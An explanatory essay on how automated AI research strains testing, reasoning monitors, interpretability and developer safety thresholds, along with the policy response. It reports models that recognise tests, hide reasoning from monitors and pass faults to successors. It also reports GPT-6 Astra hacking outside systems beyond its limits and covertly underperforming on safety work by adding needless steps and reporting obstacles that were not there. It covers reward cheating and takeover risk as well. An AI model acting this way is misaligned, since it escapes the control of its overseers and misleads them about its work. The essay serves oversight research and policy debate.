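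Even developers can't reliably predict which abilities a new model will have. OpenAI tracks its progress in pretraining with log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki said it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

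### Testing behaviour

The most direct way to study a model is to put it in many situations and see what it does, and this finds real faults. OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't stay within its authorised limits or report its own work accurately enough, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. In the same exercise, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

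Tests can cover only a small part of what a model will encounter in use. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a model that does a million tasks a day will show it about 100 times daily. Testers also look mainly for failures that somebody has already seen. AISI found earlier incidents valuable for deciding what to test, but considers spotting new kinds of failure an urgent open problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

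Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 84% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it normally would, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. AISI named this as the main limitation of its attack results, so the true rate for GPT-6 Astra could be lower or higher than 29.2%.

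### Reading the model's written reasoning

Testers know about these suspicions mostly because models write them down. A reasoning model writes text before it answers, which developers call its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and raise an alarm if an agent plans to exceed its instructions. Pachocki says this should work because the developer rewards the result of the reasoning but doesn't grade the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its plans there. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

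But the written reasoning was never a complete record. In a 2025 study that Exame describes, Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These rates may overstate the problem, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor by making a bad action sound sensible. In one security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many cases the comparison included, and two models from the same family may simply share blind spots.

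In December 2026, AISI reported that this tool is losing value. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when told to, though they struggle to do this over very long texts. In the full AISI study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

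OpenAI's models quickly got better at shaping their reasoning as instructed. In March 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking could do this only 0.3% of the time, and took the result as a good sign for safety, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In September, GPT-6 Astra did it 60.9% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the March test used longer passages, which are harder to control. But on the later test, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

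In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without writing as their pretraining improves, as measured by perplexity. Apparently, a model that predicts text better can also do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and in some of their tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. They still conclude that written reasoning will become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent.

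If they are right, the feedback loop weakens one of the main tools for supervising it. Better pretraining is one of the major goals of AI research, so agents that speed up that research also bring on the loss of visible reasoning sooner. A developer could choose to give up some capability to keep the reasoning visible. A smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that writes little, and can sometimes match its performance. But it needs more compute to answer each question, which is expensive for a company with millions of users.

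### Examining the internal workings

A third approach, interpretability research, studies a model's internal computations instead of relying on what it writes. Researchers can record every number a network computes while it processes a sentence. They look for patterns that appear whenever the model deals with a certain concept, then strengthen or remove a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Pachocki compares this to neuroscience, because in both fields researchers can discover small mechanisms but can't fully describe how the whole system behaves.

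OpenAI hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity will make up for the decline in visible reasoning. AISI thinks no other method can fully replace written reasoning yet. For now, developers must therefore rely mostly on behaviour tests, which models may recognise as tests, and on written reasoning that shows less than it used to.

This makes good safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other evidence that the newer model behaves better, such as that it more strongly resists users who try to talk it out of its rules. However, a model that is harder to monitor would also set off fewer alarms, and the count alone can't distinguish that from better behavior.

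### How automation could widen the gap

When people design a training method, someone can usually explain what it was supposed to do. An AI agent might try a thousand variations and keep the one that scores best, without anyone knowing why it works better. People also find many improvements by trial and error, but automation could make designs that nobody has explained much more common. Pachocki says that AI already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

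An unexplained design can undermine a safety method without anyone noticing. For example, the search might pick one of the architectural changes that help a model reason without writing out its steps, because it scores higher, and monitors would lose information. A developer could add a measure of monitorability to the score, but agents would then search for designs that do well on that measure, and people might still not understand those designs.

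Models can also pass faults to their successors, because a new model learns partly from text that older models wrote and grades they gave. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the text seems unrelated to the fault. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes picks up the teacher's love of cats.

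If this happened reliably, a developer couldn't protect a successor by checking its training data, since no reader would find anything wrong with the numbers. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one version, with wolves instead of cats, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the figure fell to 13%. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on and takes less compute. Frontier developers presumably adjust all the weights when they build a new model, so the effect may matter little to them. But it also appeared in GPT-4o when the model was trained through OpenAI's service for customers, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how that service trains models.

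Nief and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. Most of it came back when they switched on the add-on only where the student, a model called Qwen, processed its own name in the opening instruction. This is a success for interpretability, but it explains one odd preference in a small model, and it came the year after the original experiment. A frontier developer usually releases several new models in that time.

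Grading is a more ordinary way to pass on faults, and probably a more important one. Pachocki notes that AI usually does the grading when developers train models to behave well. If a grader gives high scores to reports that sound confident but are wrong, every model it grades learns to sound confident, and one of those models may become the next grader. Chan and colleagues also consider the deliberate case, in which a model with goals of its own "poisons" the development of its successors. By then, people might have lost the expertise needed to notice either kind of fault.

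### When new models arrive before the tests are finished

Automation could also leave less time to study each model. In an invented example, a developer needs eight weeks to test a new model for safety and six more to fix a serious fault. New models arrive 24 weeks apart at first, but the gap falls to 12 weeks and then to 6 as AI speeds up the research.

| Gap between models | When the test results arrive | Newer models finished before the fix is ready | Weeks of testing needed per year |
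|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 16 weeks before the next model | None | 17 |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks before the next model | 1 | 35 |
| 6 weeks | 2 weeks after the next model | 2 | 69 |

With a 24-week gap between models, the developer can fix the fault before the next model is finished. If the gap is six weeks, it finishes two more models that may have inherited the fault, and agents based on them may already be doing its research. A second testing team would make room for 69 weeks of testing in a year, but each model's results would still take eight weeks.

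The developer could shorten the tests to two weeks, which would again take up a third of the gap, but it would have to drop the slowest ones, such as watching how agents behave over a long project. Or it could wait for the results before it finishes the next model, which would lengthen the gap from six weeks to at least eight and slow progress to three-quarters of its pace.

The example is too pessimistic if shorter gaps between models also mean smaller changes from one to the next. A model that differs little from the last one may not need all the tests again. But in an intelligence explosion the changes don't shrink with the gaps, so each new model would be about as unfamiliar as before, and people would have less time to study it.

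### Whether AI can do the safety research

Agents that speed up other AI research could also speed up testing, interpretability and alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the invented example, suppose six of the eight weeks are spent running tests and sorting the results, and agents cut this to one week. If people still need the other two weeks to judge the findings, testing takes three weeks, most of it human judgement. That fits into a six-week gap, but would not fit into a gap shorter than three weeks.

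Safety has sometimes benefited from general AI progress. Pachocki says progress on alignment and monitoring has mostly been closely tied to overall AI progress. For example, advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor written reasoning. Claude agents have also far outdone two human researchers on a safety problem with a clear score, though the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to larger models.

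For automated safety research to work, people have to be able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between judging the research itself and judging the process that produced it, including the AI system that did the work. AI can help people judge the research, but Carlsmith doubts that such help would let ordinary crowd workers assess new work in string theory. Judging the process requires knowing whether the AI system is trustworthy, which is part of what the research is meant to find out.

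Carlsmith proposes getting around this by starting with work that people can check. If an automated researcher claims that a new monitor catches more misbehaviour, someone can run the monitor and count what it catches. If it argues that a certain kind of training can never produce a deceptive model, people have few ways to check the claim besides thinking hard about the argument. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, which presents the same ideas, is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. Automated researchers could first improve the tools for detecting bad work and deceptive models, and people could then use those tools to judge the more conceptual research.

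A reader's comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because it has objective results, such as revenue, and a company can recover from a failed attempt. It adds that only fallible people can judge alignment, and that one failure might be permanent. This objection is strong for conceptual work but weaker for finding faults in models, because a developer can plant the faults itself and so know the right answers. It could train 20 models with different hidden faults and ask automated researchers to find them without being told what they are. A method that finds 18 is better than one that finds 5, however persuasive the reports are. Natural faults may be subtler than planted ones, though, so a method that scores well might still miss them.

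In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to their safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities research. Mowshowitz quotes the company's results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors hadn't flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

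OpenAI suspects that training accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding material that looks harmful, which safety work often involves. It has no evidence that the model was trying to undermine safety research. According to Inc. Russia, the company found a grading tool that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones. Even if the cause was innocent, safety research would fall behind if agents consistently did less of it than of other work. People did notice the problem, and a simple comparison confirmed what they had seen, but it would have been harder to notice if agents had been doing the research without them.

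Pachocki has made automated alignment research a priority at OpenAI, but he doesn't expect it to be enough. In November he said AI would probably help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to match the acceleration he thinks is possible in pretraining. He therefore wants developers to slow down as well, and wrote in September that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls part of Pachocki's case circular, because his strongest argument for training smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Carlsmith's sequence is less circular if the first automated researchers do only work that people can check.

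Paul Christiano, who proposed the test for slow takeoff in 2018, is more worried. In lectures he gave in November (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He called the existing fixes "promising but partial" and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he stressed that any such number is subjective. His argument is also a reason against relying on automated safety researchers, because models that pursue high scores might produce whatever research people are most likely to approve.

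Others think the situation is still recoverable. AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, was based partly on interviews with 25 experts. When it came out, its co-author Jordan Taylor said that in his personal view oversight was "pretty decent", though not great. The report predicted that much of that oversight would erode unless developers intervened, and it recommended measuring the decline, protecting what still worked and investing in alternatives. By December, AISI had measured the decline, and parts of it were faster than Taylor and his colleagues had expected.

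## Deciding when a company has to act

If the tools for supervising AI research weaken as the research speeds up, a developer needs to decide in advance when it will act. Frontier developers do this by writing thresholds into their safety policies. Each threshold describes an ability or a pace of progress, and the company says what it will do once it reaches that threshold. A company that waits until then to decide will have to weigh the risk against a product it is about to sell.

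### How the thresholds are written

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for automated R&D that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

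The pace of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold in a year. The new pace has to be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second comparison makes it harder to reach the threshold just by recovering from a slow period.

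To apply the test, someone has to estimate the current pace, choose the baseline, attribute the difference and predict whether it will grow. METR's November estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, but its confidence interval includes 2, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. A company at 1.9 and still accelerating could therefore meet the threshold before any measurement reached 2.

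Anthropic has clarified the wording twice. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. In July, it ruled out cases in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. For example, if ideas became so hard to find that the pace would have halved without AI, but AI kept it level, the threshold would not be met. That makes sense for a test meant to catch the start of a runaway loop. But half of such a company's progress would still come from AI, and its staff could lose track of the research as easily as if progress had doubled.

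OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it revised in April 2025, has a self-improvement category with two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High, the lower level, if it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation.

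| Developer | Ability that counts | Pace that counts | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers | Twice the earlier pace | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment tests, and reports with outside review |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
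| Google DeepMind | Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates | Tighter security, and a reasoned case for safety before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI makes the strongest promise but sets the highest threshold for acting on it, a fivefold acceleration. An acceleration like the one METR measured at Anthropic would fall well short of that. Google DeepMind gives no number for the pace that would require it to act, so it could act earlier than the others or argue for longer about whether it had to.

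### What Anthropic has promised to do

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to try unconventional ways of protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, and to keep a central log of all critical development work. AI would search that log for security threats and concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems.

Until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful one paused alone. It now promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and this promise lasts only as long as its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can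 contain the risk, and it must then match their safety before continuing. Elsewhere it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Neither promise applies in a close race between companies that can't see each other's safeguards.

### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

By February, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so the February risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

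METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as below 50%, so estimates of 1% and 49% led to the same answer. The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would help rule the danger level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic asked for clarification only from the five people who at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely", which METR thought could push answers towards lower risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

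METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Its more important objection was to Anthropic's case for low risk, which had addressed only full automation. METR argued that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

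In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It also gave METR a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was therefore accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

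METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by the summer, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it. Cotra thought in November that it had (quoted in Mowshowitz). The two views are compatible because she was judging from evidence that ran to October.

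Anthropic's position changed across the documents for its stock market listing, which Zinner compares. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and around then it said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

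A company has good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores reflect research that people and agents did months earlier. If it waits for the scores, it will act late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had redacted METR's discussion of such forecasts.

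It is also unclear what the determination requires. The promises to delay and the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted reports apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold. Anthropic has said that its rate of progress meets the threshold but has not said that any particular model does. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

### What a late decision costs

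METR's assessment took 11 weeks. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about 21 weeks at the old pace. METR published its assessment on November 5, just over 16 weeks after July 15, the date the August report covered. The progress made between those dates would have taken about 31 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and a six-month gap would now allow as much progress as more than 11 months did at the old pace.

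If a company must have proof before it acts, more will happen during each review as research speeds up. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions. A threshold of 1.5 times the old pace would sometimes set off a false alarm, but a false alarm that led only to extra monitoring would do little harm.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted training

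In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research systems. On July 20, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. OpenAI says that for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. During that period, most of the computation on its Astra class of models went to testing the new safeguards.

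On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, confining the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase equaled about 85% of the chips that Astra-class models lost.

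These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only 2% or so. The restriction served its purpose, since much less work involved the dangerous model. It would have done little to slow AI research in general, although researchers may learn less from an experiment on an older model than from one on the newest. OpenAI similarly concluded that any discussion of pacing has to cover where the freed compute goes.

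Anthropic announced its own restrictions on November 30. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones.

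Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm any of this. Outsiders never saw the original pretraining date, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October. But a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, as Tech Trenches concedes, and the objection is an argument for outside verification.

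### Evaluators inside the companies

The terms for outside review of Anthropic's work have improved this year. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It could also veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing in either case. By the November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions freely.

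In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

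Evaluators already inside a company don't have to spend weeks negotiating access, so they could notice an acceleration sooner. They could also confirm that the company had kept to a waiting period. However, these arrangements are voluntary, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to antagonise it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027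 and will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

Companies automate research mostly with models they use only internally, often before any release. California's law covers this use by requiring developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from it. But a doubling in the pace of research isn't an incident, so it wouldn't trigger the law's deadlines for reporting incidents. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose standard reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, how companies divide spending between people and compute, and how companies supervise internal systems.

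Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of them law by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that requirement by itself would come too late to govern the model's use in research. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest on automation. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would advance in that time as much as it previously did in nearly three years.

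### The case for a verified slowdown

The main argument for slowing down is that people need time to study each new model before it helps build the next. A developer can't provide that time alone, because its rivals would carry on. If every developer could verify that the others had slowed, each could be cautious without falling behind. In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort of this kind. It had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at publication, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

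Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can work on its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because a fixed wait slows a fast feedback loop proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose each generation takes 12 weeks and can't begin until the last model is free to help. A 90-day wait, about 13 weeks, then roughly halves the pace. If a generation takes only six weeks, the same wait cuts the pace to about a third of what it would otherwise be, while a 14-day wait cuts it to three-quarters. The effect would be smaller in practice, since older models could keep working during the wait.

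OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei within hours by proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Such a limit addresses the danger more directly than a waiting period, but it is harder to check because someone would have to measure general intelligence beyond the human level. An evaluator can check a waiting period against a calendar and the company's logs.

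### The case against

Rivals are the most immediate difficulty. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if China didn't slow down as well. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Google DeepMind and OpenAI supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. But racing also has dangers. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might threaten or attack a rival first if it expects that rival to gain a decisive military lead from an intelligence explosion.

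Critics also fear abuse of power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam adds that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers. Both risks are real. A regulator that could extend a wait indefinitely would need firm limits on its power, and rules that apply only above a high level of compute or revenue would spare most newcomers. But concentrated power is also one of the main dangers of an unchecked intelligence explosion, which could leave a single company or government able to outthink everyone else.

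Finally, slowing down postpones benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so a long delay could lead to many preventable deaths. A single unnecessary 90-day wait would delay those benefits by up to 90 days, although repeated waits would add up. Losing control of a highly capable system, however, might be irreversible. This difference favors short waits, which end unless someone finds a problem, over an open-ended halt. Amodei considers an open-ended halt neither feasible nor desirable, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).
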